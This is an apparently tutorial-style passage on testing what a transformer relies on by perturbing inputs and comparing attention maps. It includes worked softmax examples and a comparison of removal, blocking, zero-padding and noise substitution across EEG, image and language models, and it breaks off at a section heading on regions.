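# Attention shifts under input perturbation as a test of what a transformer relies on

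## What attention weights are and what it means to rely on an input

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of pieces, such as words, and repeatedly updates its representation of each piece by mixing in information from the others. The attention weights are the proportions of that mixture. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and researchers have since applied it to images, brain recordings and many other kinds of data.

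The network computes attention weights for every input, and anyone who can run it can usually save the weights and plot them over the sentence, picture or scalp. Researchers disagree about how far such a plot explains the network's answer by showing which words decided it. One way to test this is to remove or corrupt part of the input, run the network again, and see how the attention in each layer changes and whether the answer changes with it. Interpreting the result requires some knowledge of how the weights arise and a clear definition of what it means for a model to rely on an input.

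### How words, images and electrode signals become tokens

A transformer works on tokens, and what counts as a token depends on the data. For text, a program first splits the sentence into words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, which had about 37,000 entries in the English–German system of Vaswani and colleagues. The network looks up a vector (a list of numbers, 512 in their base model) for each token. It then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because nothing else in the design records word order.

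*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applies the scheme to images with as few changes as possible. It cuts the image into square patches and treats each patch as a word. An image of H by W pixels with patches P pixels wide gives HW/P² tokens, so a 512 × 512 image with 16-pixel patches gives 1,024. An extra classification token, which holds no image content of its own, is added at the front, and the classifier takes this token's final state as input.

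Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, each of which provides one channel of signal. In LaBraM, the EEG model that Jiang, Zhao and Lu presented in *Large Brain Model for Learning Generic Representations with Tremendous EEG Data* (2024), a token is one second of signal from one channel, or 200 samples. Four seconds from 64 electrodes make 256 tokens, the most the model accepts. Each token also has one learned vector for the second it covers and another for its electrode. A more recent model, REVE, computes the position vector from the electrode's three-dimensional coordinates and the segment's place in time. The small version of REVE described in *What masking geometry works best for EEG foundation models?* (2026) uses one-second segments, each overlapping the next by a tenth of a second.

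One electrode therefore corresponds to several tokens, and silencing it for a whole recording alters all of them. Some models have no such correspondence, such as BrainOmni, one of six EEG models that Širca, Alimardani and colleagues tested in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026). BrainOmni compresses the channels into a fixed set of latent variables before the transformer starts. None of its attention weights corresponds to a single electrode, so nobody can plot them on a map of the scalp.

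### One attention head by hand

Take an invented model that decides from three electrodes, A, B and C, whether a person moved the right hand or the left. Each electrode supplies one token, and a classification token collects from all three. (To keep the sums short, the classification token gives itself no weight, and the model has one layer and no other parts.)

A transformer multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. When a token collects information, the network matches its query against the key of each token it can draw on. The value holds the content that can be collected from that token. Each token's score is the dot product of the collecting token's query with that token's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because they suspected that vectors with many entries produce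 large dot products, at which the softmax, the next step, barely responds to training.

Let the query be (2, 0, 1, 1) and the keys be as follows:

| Electrode | Key | Dot product | Score | Exponential | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (5, 0) |
| B | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 3) |
| C | (0, 3, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (0, 2) |

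The keys have four entries, so the scores are half the dot products. Softmax turns scores into weights by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here the exponentials add up to 11.11, so A's weight is 7.39/11.11, or 0.665. The weights always sum to 1. An input that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.72 times its weight, whatever the other scores are.

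The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. The first number is 0.665 × 5 = 3.33. The second is 0.245 × 3 + 0.090 × 2, or 0.73 + 0.18 = 0.91. The classification token receives the vector (3.33, 0.91).

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, a study of language models, that attention scores, attention weights and outputs are separate quantities. A weight can change without any change in its own score if another score changes, and the output can change even when all the weights stay the same, because a value vector has changed.

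In a full transformer, every token has its own query, so the weights form a square table called the attention map, with a row for each token collecting information and a column for each token supplying it. Each row sums to 1, while a column's sum varies and is the total attention its token receives. For 256 EEG tokens, the table has 65,536 entries.

### Heads, layers and the residual connection

A transformer computes many such tables. The original design runs eight heads in parallel in every layer, each with its own matrices for queries, keys and values, then joins their outputs and passes them through one more matrix. The smallest vision transformer of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 attention maps for a single image. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately, so attention is the only step in a layer that moves information from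 one token to another.

It is not the only way forward, however. Each layer adds the output of its heads to the vector that the token already had:

$$\text{new vector} = \text{old vector} + \text{attention output}$$

This is called the residual connection. (The full formula also rescales the vectors.) If B gets zero weight from every other token in some layer, its vector still reaches the next layer, where other heads may use it. B's vector may also reach the output without going through attention. Širca and colleagues report that the classifier in REVE takes all the final tokens, joined end to end, as its input, while the one in LaBraM takes their average, so B feeds directly into the classifier in both models. A low weight for B, even in every layer, therefore does not prove that the model did not use B.

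Attention weights are also harder to interpret in deeper layers. In the first layer, B's token holds only the signal from electrode B. Ten layers later, that signal is mixed with information from other tokens, so attention to B's position is no longer the same as attention to B's signal. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) lists this as a major limitation of plotting raw attention, because the mixing makes it hard to trace a prediction back to particular input tokens.

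### Reliance as a claim about what would have happened

A model relies on an input to the extent that its output would have been different in a run without that input's information.

Statisticians had a measure of this kind before anyone applied it to transformers. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines "model reliance" by comparing a model's ordinary average loss (a loss is a penalty for wrong predictions) with its average loss after a swap that gives each case the value of one variable from an unrelated case. The swap preserves the variable's overall distribution but destroys its connection with the answer. If the loss after the swap divided by the ordinary loss is 1, the model does not rely on the variable. A ratio below 1 is also possible but harder to interpret, because it means the model does better with the variable scrambled.

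The model stays fixed throughout, so the number measures the reliance of one trained model and reveals little about the task. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) gives every sufficiently good model for a task its own list of reliances, with one entry per variable. One model may rely heavily on an electrode that an equally accurate model hardly uses, and the first model might learn to use another input instead if it were retrained without that electrode.

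One can measure the change in the output for a single input, or the change in accuracy over a whole test set. The two measures can give different results, because an output may change a lot without changing which answer the model gives.

### Attention, relevance and accuracy loss

People who ask what a model "looked at" may mean any of three quantities. The first is the attention an input receives. The second is the input's relevance in an attribution map, which divides the output among the inputs. Relevance propagation, for example, passes the output backwards through the layers under rules that keep the total constant, until every input has a share. The third is the accuracy the model loses without the input's information, and only this one measures reliance directly.

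The three-electrode model shows how much they can differ. In this example, its classifier reads only the second number in the head's output and answers "right hand" if that number is positive and "left hand" if it is negative. The attention weights are the same on every trial, and A's value is always (5, 0). On half of the trials the movement is vigorous, and B's value is (0, 3) for the right hand or (0, −3) for the left. On the other half the movement is faint, and B picks up nothing. C picks up every movement weakly, with a value of (0, 2) for the right hand or (0, −2) for the left, so the model is always correct.

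| Electrode | Attention weight | Relevance (average size) | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.665 | 0 | 100% |
| B | 0.245 | 0.37 | 100% |
| C | 0.090 | 0.18 | 75% |

Relevance here is the attention weight times the part of the value that the classifier reads. It is 0.73 for B on vigorous trials and zero on faint ones, and 0.18 for C on all trials. Attention, relevance and reliance each rank a different electrode first. A receives two thirds of the attention but contributes nothing. B contributes most, but the model can do without it because C indicates the correct answer on every trial. C receives the least attention and has much lower relevance than B on vigorous trials, but without C the model must guess when the movement is faint, and it guesses wrong half the time.

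*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) analyzes a one-layer text classifier mathematically and shows that when the final layer cancels a token's value, the token has no influence, however much attention it receives. The paper also compares ways of explaining a sentiment classifier's output on the sentence "attention based explanations are popular but questionable". Attention ranked "popular" first, whether averaged over the heads or taken at its maximum. Neither the gradient-based methods, which measure how steeply the output changes as a word's vector changes, nor LIME, which deletes words at random and fits a simple model to the results, ranked it first. All the methods ranked "questionable" highly, but only LIME and one of the gradient methods marked it as counting against a positive verdict. Attention weights can't show this because they are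 never negative.

Attention weights still give some evidence of what a model relies on. A weight multiplies everything an input contributes through a head, so an input with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing through that head. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses this to explain why attention can correlate with the effect of deleting image regions. The correlation will be good where the values are similar in size and the classifier uses all of them, which has to be checked in each model.

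Accuracy loss also needs careful interpretation, because it depends on how the information is removed. Deleting B doesn't reduce the invented model's accuracy. Swapping B's signal for one from a random trial lowers accuracy to 75%, because a strong reading for the wrong hand outweighs C. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how well the model does without B, and the second how well it does when B's signal is unrelated to the current trial.

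### The method in four steps

1. Run the model on the intact input and save the attention map of every layer, together with the output.
2. Perturb one part of the input (delete it, set it to zero or put noise in its place) and leave the rest of the input and the model as they were.
3. Run the model again and save the same maps and the new output.
4. Compare the maps layer by layer, and compare the outputs. Over a labelled test set, compare accuracy too.

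Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe an attention map on its own as mainly a factual explanation of what the model attended to. Comparing maps with and without an intervention gives a counterfactual explanation. That comparison is still about attention, though, and the outputs in the fourth step connect it to reliance. In their EEG work, Širca and colleagues report attention maps, relevance maps and losses of accuracy under perturbation as separate results. For text, Li and colleagues propose adding up the attention that each output segment gives to each source segment, then comparing the totals for a clean and a perturbed prompt. They call the shift a diagnostic proxy and don't treat it as a causal explanation.

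This example applies the four steps to the invented model on a vigorous right-hand trial. The clean weights of A, B and C are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the classifier's reading is 0.91. Deleting B raises the weights of A and C to 0.881 and 0.119 and lowers the reading to 0.24, which is still the right answer. That answer now comes entirely from C, whose weight rose by 0.03. A contributes nothing before or after the deletion, but because it received nearly nine tenths of B's former share, someone with only the two maps might conclude that it now stands in for B. No score changed, so the whole shift follows from the rule that the weights sum to 1.

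## Ways to remove or corrupt an input

In the three-electrode model, deleting B only took information away, while swapping its signal for one from a random trial also added misleading evidence. Li and Janson (2024) call these two effects deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Spoofing happens when a replacement value makes the model treat the input as a different one, or clashes with the rest of the input so badly that the model's internal values no longer resemble any from training. A test of reliance is meant to measure the effect of deletion, so spoofing is a source of error. Perturbations differ mainly in how much spoofing they cause.

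### Removing a token or blocking attention to it

Removal discards a token before the first layer, so no other token can attend to it. This tests how well the trained model does without that input. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) applied removal to vision transformers in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They added the position vectors before dropping the tokens of the chosen patches, so the remaining tokens kept their original positions. The attention layers could process the shorter sequence because they work on sets of any size. Convolutional networks slide small filters across a complete rectangle of pixels, so they need a value for every pixel.

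An EEG model can run with channels removed if it identifies each channel by a learned vector or by coordinates and accepts a subset of the channels it trained on. Four of the six models that Širca and colleagues tested can. But removing a single electrode may delete less information than it seems to, because the researchers subtract the average of all electrodes from each one before perturbing the input, a standard step in EEG work. The channels then sum to zero at every instant, so a single missing channel equals minus the sum of the others. A network might not use this information, but it is still in the input. If a whole region is missing, only the sum of its channels can be recovered.

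Blocking keeps the token in the sequence but adds minus infinity to its score before softmax, which makes its attention weight exactly 0. The researcher can choose which tokens may not attend to it, and in which layers, so blocking is suitable for finding out where information travels. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues gave two language models prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models complete with "Apple". They stopped the last position from attending to the subject's name in a window of neighbouring layers (9 of the 48 layers in GPT-2, 5 of the 28 in GPT-J). In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%. Blocking the prompt's other words cut it by 35% to 45%, and the effect was largest in earlier layers.

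The model may still rely on a token even if blocking connections to it in a few layers causes only a small loss, since the information may arrive through other layers or through a third token. A large loss needs to be compared with a control. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which blocks connections in windows of four layers, notes that this changes the computation but not the input, so it also blocks other kinds of connection in the same layers as controls.

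Blocking a token everywhere has the same effect as removing it. *Cloak* (2026) uses this to hide a robot's gripper from the robot's control network. It blocks the gripper's patches in every layer of the image encoder, and again in the larger network that receives the encoder's output. The second block is necessary because the encoder still outputs a final vector for each blocked token, which classifiers like those in LaBraM and REVE would read.

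Some studies mask attention after softmax. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) sets the masked tokens' columns in the attention maps to zero. The rows then sum to less than 1 unless they are rescaled, so the results are not interchangeable with those from masking before softmax.

### Zeros, averages and borrowed signals

Zero-padding keeps an input's token and sets its values to zero. It is easy to program, works with any architecture, and remains common. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026), for example, tests explanations of image classifiers by setting 196 patches to zero one after another.

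Zero is still a value, though. In an image it usually means black. In EEG recordings that have had the average subtracted, it means that the electrode's voltage equals the average over the scalp. The token also keeps its position vector, so it still has a key and receives attention. Zero-padding is therefore a narrower test than removal, because it shows only how the model responds when this electrode gives a flat line. The difference can be large, and Širca and colleagues found that EEG models lose less accuracy when channels are removed than when they are zero-padded. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the same point about values inside a network, where there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral.

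Two alternatives use real data. The first replaces the input with its average over many examples, which shows how the model performs when it has only typical information. The second replaces the input with its value from another example, as in the swap of B's signal, which shows how the model performs when the input looks normal but is unrelated to the current example.

Both delete less than removal does. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that they delete only the information that varies across the reference examples. If every reference trial were a right-hand movement, swapping B's signal among them would not remove the information that the right hand moved. The reference set therefore has to cover all the answers that the model must tell apart. Averaging also works poorly for brain rhythms, because their peaks fall at different moments in different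 trials and largely cancel out. The average is then close to a flat line, and the test is effectively zero-padding.

Li and Janson measured how much the choice of replacement matters in GPT-2-small, a small language model. They disabled one attention head or feed-forward layer at a time while the model completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For each component, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least harm. A constant carries no information about the sentence, so any extra harm from another uninformative replacement must be spoofing. For the median component, the loss with the best constant was 11.1% of the loss with zeros, 17.7% of the loss with values from other sentences and 33.0% of the loss with averages, so nearly nine tenths of the apparent importance under zeroing was spoofing. These percentages apply to the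 internal parts of one model on one task and may differ considerably for electrodes or image patches.

### Added noise and noise substitution

Added noise leaves the original signal in place and partly covers it. It shows how much corruption the model tolerates. Researchers state the strength of the noise as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels:

$$\text{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

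Power here is the average squared deviation of a signal from its mean. To find how strong the noise must be for a given ratio, one turns the formula round:

$$P_{\text{noise}} = \frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{10^{\text{SNR}/10}}$$

At −5 dB, the signal's power is divided by 10^−0.5, or 0.316, to get the noise power, so the noise has about 3.2 times the signal's power. At 5 dB, it has about 0.32 times the signal's power. Amplitude is proportional to the square root of power, so if an EEG signal has a typical amplitude of 10 microvolts, the noise has a typical amplitude of about 18 microvolts at −5 dB and about 5.6 at 5 dB.

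| SNR | Noise power relative to signal | Noise amplitude relative to signal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 5 dB | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 0 dB | 1 | 1 |
| −3 dB | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| −5 dB | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| −15 dB | 32 | 5.6 |

Širca and colleagues used all six levels for white noise, which is equally strong at all frequencies, and all but the last for pink noise, which is stronger at low frequencies. They filtered the noise as they did the recordings, to keep it within the band the models normally receive. Their signal-to-noise ratios need careful reading because they computed the signal's power over all channels of a trial together and added equally strong noise to each, so a quiet electrode had a worse ratio than the stated one. The "signal" also included any noise already in the recording. They generated the noise independently for each channel, whereas real disturbances spread across neighbouring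 electrodes. They acknowledge that their pink noise may be less disruptive than the biological noise it imitates.

Adding noise to part of an input can fail to reveal that a model depends on it. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) that a model may depend heavily on part of an image and still be robust to noise or blurring there, because most of the information survives.

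Noise substitution avoids this by replacing the original signal with noise of ordinary strength. It shows what happens when an input seems active but has no content. Širca and colleagues filtered white noise the same way as the data and scaled it until its typical amplitude matched the median of the intact channels. They used it only to test attribution maps, not to measure accuracy. Zeros would have been a poor control for that test because one of their attribution methods multiplies each input value by a gradient, so it gives a zeroed channel no relevance regardless of what the model does. The noise still differs from real EEG because it lacks the usual predominance of slow rhythms and is unrelated to the neighbouring channels.

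### When the model reacts to the strangeness of the input

A perturbed input may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the output may change because the input is strange, even if the removed information was irrelevant. Jain and colleagues named this distortion missingness bias and measured it on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared a convolutional network, ResNet-50, with a small vision transformer, ViT-S, as they removed more and more 16 × 16 pixel patches. They blacked out the patches for the ResNet and dropped the corresponding tokens for the transformer.

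The ResNet's answers drifted towards a few unrelated categories such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. They changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, and with a quarter of the image gone they were mostly unrelated to the picture. The transformer's answer often stayed the same, and when it changed, the new answer was usually related to the old one. Filling the patches with the average colour or random colours gave much the same results as filling them with black. Blurring reduced the bias but left many objects recognisable.

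Comparing a ResNet given blacked-out patches with a transformer given dropped tokens changes the architecture and the perturbation at once, so Jain and colleagues also tested the transformer with blacked-out patches. It still did much better than the ResNet, though not as well as it did with dropped tokens. Much of the transformer's advantage therefore came from its architecture, and the rest came from dropping tokens instead of blacking out patches.

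The bias also spoils explanations that depend on perturbation. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on images with eight different fill colours for the masked parts. For the ResNet, LIME's top-ranked regions agreed across colours little more than randomly chosen regions would have. When they checked the explanations by masking the top-ranked regions, the ResNet's answers changed about as fast with random rankings as with LIME's.

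Balasubramanian and Feizi found evidence that a network can react to the mask itself as well as to the lost information. If only the lost information mattered, masking the most informative patches first should reduce accuracy fastest. They measured the area under ResNet-50's accuracy curve as patches were masked, where a larger area means a slower decline. With black patches, the area was 0.340 when the most informative patches were masked first and 0.181 when the order was random, so random masking did more damage. Randomly scattered black squares resemble a crossword, while the most informative patches usually lie together. The outline of a mask can also reveal the object it hides.

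Layer masking carries the mask through every layer of the convolutional network and fills in a narrow border from neighbouring values, so that the filters don't respond to an artificial edge. With this method, ResNet-50 kept more than 70% accuracy when up to half the patches were removed.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has moved to medical data, where a biased test could mislead a doctor about what a model uses. *Identifying Critical Tokens for Accurate Predictions in Transformer-based Medical Imaging Models* (2025) removes tokens one by one to avoid missingness bias. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show that transformers can also have this bias when researchers black out patches. Their vision transformer correctly found a brain tumour in a scan, but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour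 visible.

Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the model chooses each class on perturbed and on clean inputs, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

Here *p* is a class's share of the answers on perturbed inputs and *q* is its share on clean ones. If a model answers "tumour" and "healthy" equally often on clean scans but "healthy" 90% of the time on perturbed ones, D is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. D is 0 when the shares stay the same. It misses errors that cancel out, so a model that guessed at random between the two classes on perturbed scans would also score 0.

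MCal corrects the bias that perturbed inputs introduce. It leaves the model frozen and applies a fitted linear transformation to its output scores, so that its answers on perturbed inputs match its answers on clean ones as closely as possible. Across medical images, exam questions and tables of patient data, this often reduced the bias more than retraining or changing the architecture did. XGBoost, a program that builds decision trees, has built-in support for missing values, but using it increased the bias on two of the datasets.

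However, MCal offers little help with attention maps because it acts after the last layer. The maps still come from the uncorrected model processing an input unlike its training data, so interpreting them requires a perturbation that keeps the input close to that data.

### Mains noise as a neutral replacement

For electrical recordings, Ellis, Sendi and colleagues (2023), in *Novel methods for elucidating modality importance in multimodal electrophysiology classifiers*, propose replacing the input with mains noise because they argue that a signal of pure zeros is highly irregular in this kind of data. Lights, power lines and nearby equipment add interference at 50 or 60 Hz, and a faulty electrode may pick up only this noise. A classifier's training data should therefore include it, and the classifier should have learned to ignore it.

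They tested the idea on a convolutional network that uses brain, eye and muscle signals to sort 30-second stretches of sleep into five stages. After scaling each electrode's recording to a standard deviation of 1, they replaced one type of signal at a time with a 50 Hz sine wave of amplitude 0.1 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. They also ran the test with zeros as the replacement and report high agreement between methods. The choice of replacement may therefore have mattered less for this network than the argument implies.

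The recordings had 100 samples per second, only two per cycle of a 50 Hz wave. The size of the sampled wave therefore depends on where in the cycle the samples fall. A sine wave that starts at zero gives a sample of zero every time, which leaves only the random noise.

The argument also holds only if mains noise reaches the model. Ellis and colleagues did not filter their data, but Širca and colleagues filter out 50 and 60 Hz before any of their models receives the data. That filter would remove most mains noise inserted before it, leaving something close to zero-padding, while noise inserted after it would be a signal the models had rarely received in this form. For models with such filters, the better substitute is noise of ordinary strength at frequencies the filter lets through.

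### Retraining after removal

One can also make the perturbed inputs familiar by training on them, instead of finding a familiar replacement. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* as a way to grade attribution methods, and called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". An attribution method ranks the pixels of every image by estimated importance. In both the training and test images, the researchers replace the top-ranked share of pixels with the average colour. They then train a network from scratch and measure its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better ranking.

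To show why they thought retraining was necessary, Hooker et al. replaced 90% of the pixels in each image at random. The original ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% on clean images to 0.5%. New networks trained on the degraded images averaged 63.53% over five runs. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held enough information for most of the task, and the original network's drop in accuracy was largely due to the unfamiliar input.

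The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one that produced the ranking. Suppose someone retrained the three-electrode model on trials in which B's signal always came from a random trial. The new model would learn to ignore B, use C and reach 100% accuracy. That would show that the task doesn't require B, but not how the original model uses B. Hooker and colleagues concede that the retrained model is different, but reply that if accuracy drops even after retraining, the removed inputs very likely informed the original model too. If accuracy doesn't drop, the inputs may have been useless or redundant, and only removing larger shares of the inputs can distinguish the two.

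Retraining is reasonable for grading attribution methods, though *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that the blurriness of an attribution map biases its score. It doesn't carry over to attention, because a retrained network has new queries and keys. A difference between its attention maps and the original's would mix the effects of the perturbation and the new training. Jain and colleagues also found retraining unnecessary for vision transformers with dropped tokens. When they trained new networks with half the patches missing, the ResNet's behaviour under masking changed a great deal, while the transformer's hardly changed.

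The objection doesn't apply when the model was trained with missing inputs from the start. REVE's training dropped 10% of the channels. *ZUNA1.1* (2026), an EEG model that cleans up recordings and fills in missing channels, was trained with random electrodes missing, with whole scalp regions missing, and with only the few electrodes of a consumer headset. A missing channel is an ordinary input for such a model if the test marks it as missing the same way training did.

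### Choosing a perturbation

No single perturbation isolates the effect of losing an input in every model, so it helps to run two with different side effects. If removing the input and replacing it with noise shift attention in the same way, neither the shorter sequence nor the noise is likely to be the whole cause.

| Perturbation | What it removes | What it adds | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
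| Removal | The token and all its content | Nothing in its place, but a shorter sequence | First choice for reliance, if the model accepts a variable set of inputs |
| Blocking before softmax | Chosen routes from the token to others | A computation that may never have occurred in training | To find the layers in which information moves, with control blocks |
| Zero-padding | The input's values | A flat line or black patch whose token still receives attention | To imitate a flat signal, or when the model needs a fixed set of inputs |
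| Average | Whatever varies across the reference examples | A typical value, which may itself be unrealistic | When averages look like real inputs |
| Another example's signal | The link between the input and the current case | Realistic but possibly misleading evidence | To test dependence on the right content, with a varied reference set |
| Added noise | Part of the signal, depending on the SNR | Noise on top of what survives | To measure tolerance of poor recordings |
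| Noise substitution | The whole signal | Activity of ordinary strength without content | To check results from removal or zero-padding |
| Mains-frequency noise | The whole signal | The output of a faulty electrode | For electrical recordings, if the model trained on unfiltered data |

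## How softmax moves attention when one input changes

Removing an electrode raises the attention weights of all the others, even in a model that does not otherwise respond to the removal. Each row of an attention map must still sum to 1, so softmax redistributes the removed electrode's share among the remaining electrodes. A shift in attention is evidence about the model only where it differs from the shift that this redistribution alone produces.

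### Removal with fixed scores

Let Z be the sum of exponentials by which softmax divides. Suppose a researcher removes token *k* and the other scores stay as they were. The sum loses one term:

$$Z' = Z - e^{s_k} = Z(1-\alpha_k)$$

Every other token keeps its own exponential, so its new weight is

$$\alpha_j' = \frac{e^{s_j}}{Z(1-\alpha_k)} = \frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_k}$$

Removing a token renormalises the remaining attention weights, multiplying them all by the same factor, which depends only on how much attention the removed token had. Removing a token with a weight of 0.05 raises the other weights by about 5%. If its weight was 0.5, the others double, and if it was 0.9, they grow tenfold. When several tokens are removed at once, such as all the one-second segments from one electrode, the factor depends on their combined weight in the same way.

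The ratios between the remaining tokens' attention weights do not change. If one token had three times the weight of another, it still does, so the tokens that already had the most attention gain the most. That is why A received most of B's share in the three-electrode model, even though A contributed nothing to the answer.

*Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) proves that adding minus infinity to a score before softmax gives the same weights as setting that score's weight to zero afterwards and rescaling the row to sum to 1.

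Economists who model choices call the constant ratios "independence from irrelevant alternatives", and they have long known that this property can give wrong predictions. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, uses the standard example of commuters who either drive or take a blue bus. If a red but otherwise identical bus is added, it should take passengers only from the blue bus, but under constant ratios it also takes some drivers. If the red bus then stops running, its passengers should switch to the blue one, but under constant ratios some of them drive instead.

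Neighbouring electrodes are like the two buses because they record much the same signal. But if the other electrodes' scores stay fixed, softmax changes a neighbour's weight by the same amount as that of a distant electrode that started with the same weight. So if attention moves mainly to a neighbour that started with no more attention than the rest, some of those scores must have changed.

### Renormalisation also changes the output

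The three-electrode model keeps its full accuracy without A. But removing A raises the weights of B and C to 0.731 and 0.269, and raises the classifier's reading on a vigorous right-hand trial from 0.91 to 2.73. Measuring reliance by the change in the output would therefore show a large effect.

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, derive the size of this effect for any set of discarded tokens. For a single token *k* with value *v*, where *z* is the head's output before removal and *z′* its output afterwards, the result is

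$$z - z' = \alpha_k\,(v_k - z')$$

The output stays the same only if the removed value equals the weighted average of the remaining ones. Removing a value of zero can therefore change the output. The second number in A's value is 0 and the weighted average of the rest is 2.73, so the difference is 0.665 × (0 − 2.73), or −1.82.

The rescaling matters in real models too. Mudarisov and colleagues kept only the most-attended tokens at every head and layer of several language models, either with their original weights or with weights rescaled to sum to 1. Rescaling could substantially reduce the number of tokens a model needed to keep its loss close to normal, so part of the damage from discarding tokens came from the smaller total weight rather than from the lost content.

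### When the scores change as well

Let *d* be the change in a token's score. The token's exponential is then multiplied by the exponential of *d*. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the old sum gives the general rule:

$$\alpha_j' = \frac{\alpha_j\, e^{d_j}}{\sum_i \alpha_i\, e^{d_i}}$$

The denominator is the average of all tokens' factors, weighted by their old attention. A token gains attention if its factor is above that average and loses attention if it is below. Removing a token is the special case in which its score falls to minus infinity and the other scores do not change.

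A weight can therefore rise while its score falls. Suppose A, B and C again start with scores of 2, 1 and 0. If A's score falls by 2 and the other two fall by 0.5 each, B's weight rises from 0.245 to 0.506 and C's from 0.090 to 0.186. Both weights roughly double, although both tokens match the query less well than before.

*Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) points out that the weights in a row cannot all fall together, even when no token in the context is worth attending to. The weight must still go to some token, for instance an attention sink, which receives much attention but contributes little content.

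Adding the same amount to every score in a row does not change the attention weights, because the common factor cancels in the softmax. Many transformers add the same learned vector, a bias, to every key, which shifts all the scores in a row equally. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) therefore drops the key bias from its formula for the attention weights in GPT-2.

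The rule also translates between changes in weights and changes in scores. *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (2024) shows that multiplying some tokens' weights by a factor and rescaling the row is the same as adding the factor's logarithm to their scores. Halving a weight before rescaling, for example, is equivalent to subtracting 0.69 from the score. In the other direction, two attention maps reveal how much one token's score changed relative to another's:

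$$d_i - d_j = \ln\frac{\alpha_i'}{\alpha_j'} - \ln\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_j}$$

They cannot reveal a change common to all the scores.

Equal changes in score do not produce equal changes in attention. If only token *k*'s score changes, and only slightly, its weight changes by about

$$\alpha_k(1-\alpha_k)\,d_k$$

Raising a token's score by 0.1 adds 0.025 to its attention weight if that weight was 0.5, but less than 0.005 if it was 0.05. A small shift in weight on a token that gets little attention can therefore reflect the same change in score as a much larger shift on a token that gets more.

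### Why zero-padding is not removal

A score of minus infinity contributes nothing to the softmax sum. A score of 0 contributes the exponential of 0, which is 1, so the token goes on taking a share of the attention. *AtMan* (2023), a method for explaining a transformer's predictions by suppressing tokens, draws the same distinction. In the three-electrode model the difference is considerable:

| | A | B | C |
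|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, scores 2, 1 and 0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| A removed | – | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| A's score set to 0 | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.212 |

B has 2.72 times the weight of C in every row. The last two rows differ only because A still has more than a fifth of the attention when its score is 0.

Setting a score to 0 can even increase its attention weight. If C's score had been −3, changing it to 0 would have raised C's weight from 0.005 to 0.090. Someone comparing the two attention maps might think that the model had started relying on C, when C had in fact stopped providing information.

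The weight given to a score of 0 depends entirely on the other scores. Softmax uses only the differences between scores, so 12, 11 and 10 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. Changing the 12 to 0 reduces its weight to about 0.00001, which practically removes it. The scores −8, −9 and −10 also give the same weights, but changing the −8 to 0 raises its weight to more than 0.999.

A zero-padded input can still have a nonzero score, because its token keeps its position vector and may also have a bias from the step that turns signals into tokens. The model computes the key from what remains. Many transformers first rescale each token's vector to a standard size, which can make this key as long as any other. The key bias cancels, as before, but the position vectors don't, because they differ from token to token.

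Suppose that A's position vector and biases alone gave it a score of 1.5. After zero-padding, the weights of A, B and C would be 0.547, 0.331 and 0.122, so A would receive over half of the attention even though its electrode had a flat signal. No general formula gives the weight of a zeroed token, so it has to come from the perturbed map.

### The rule for regions

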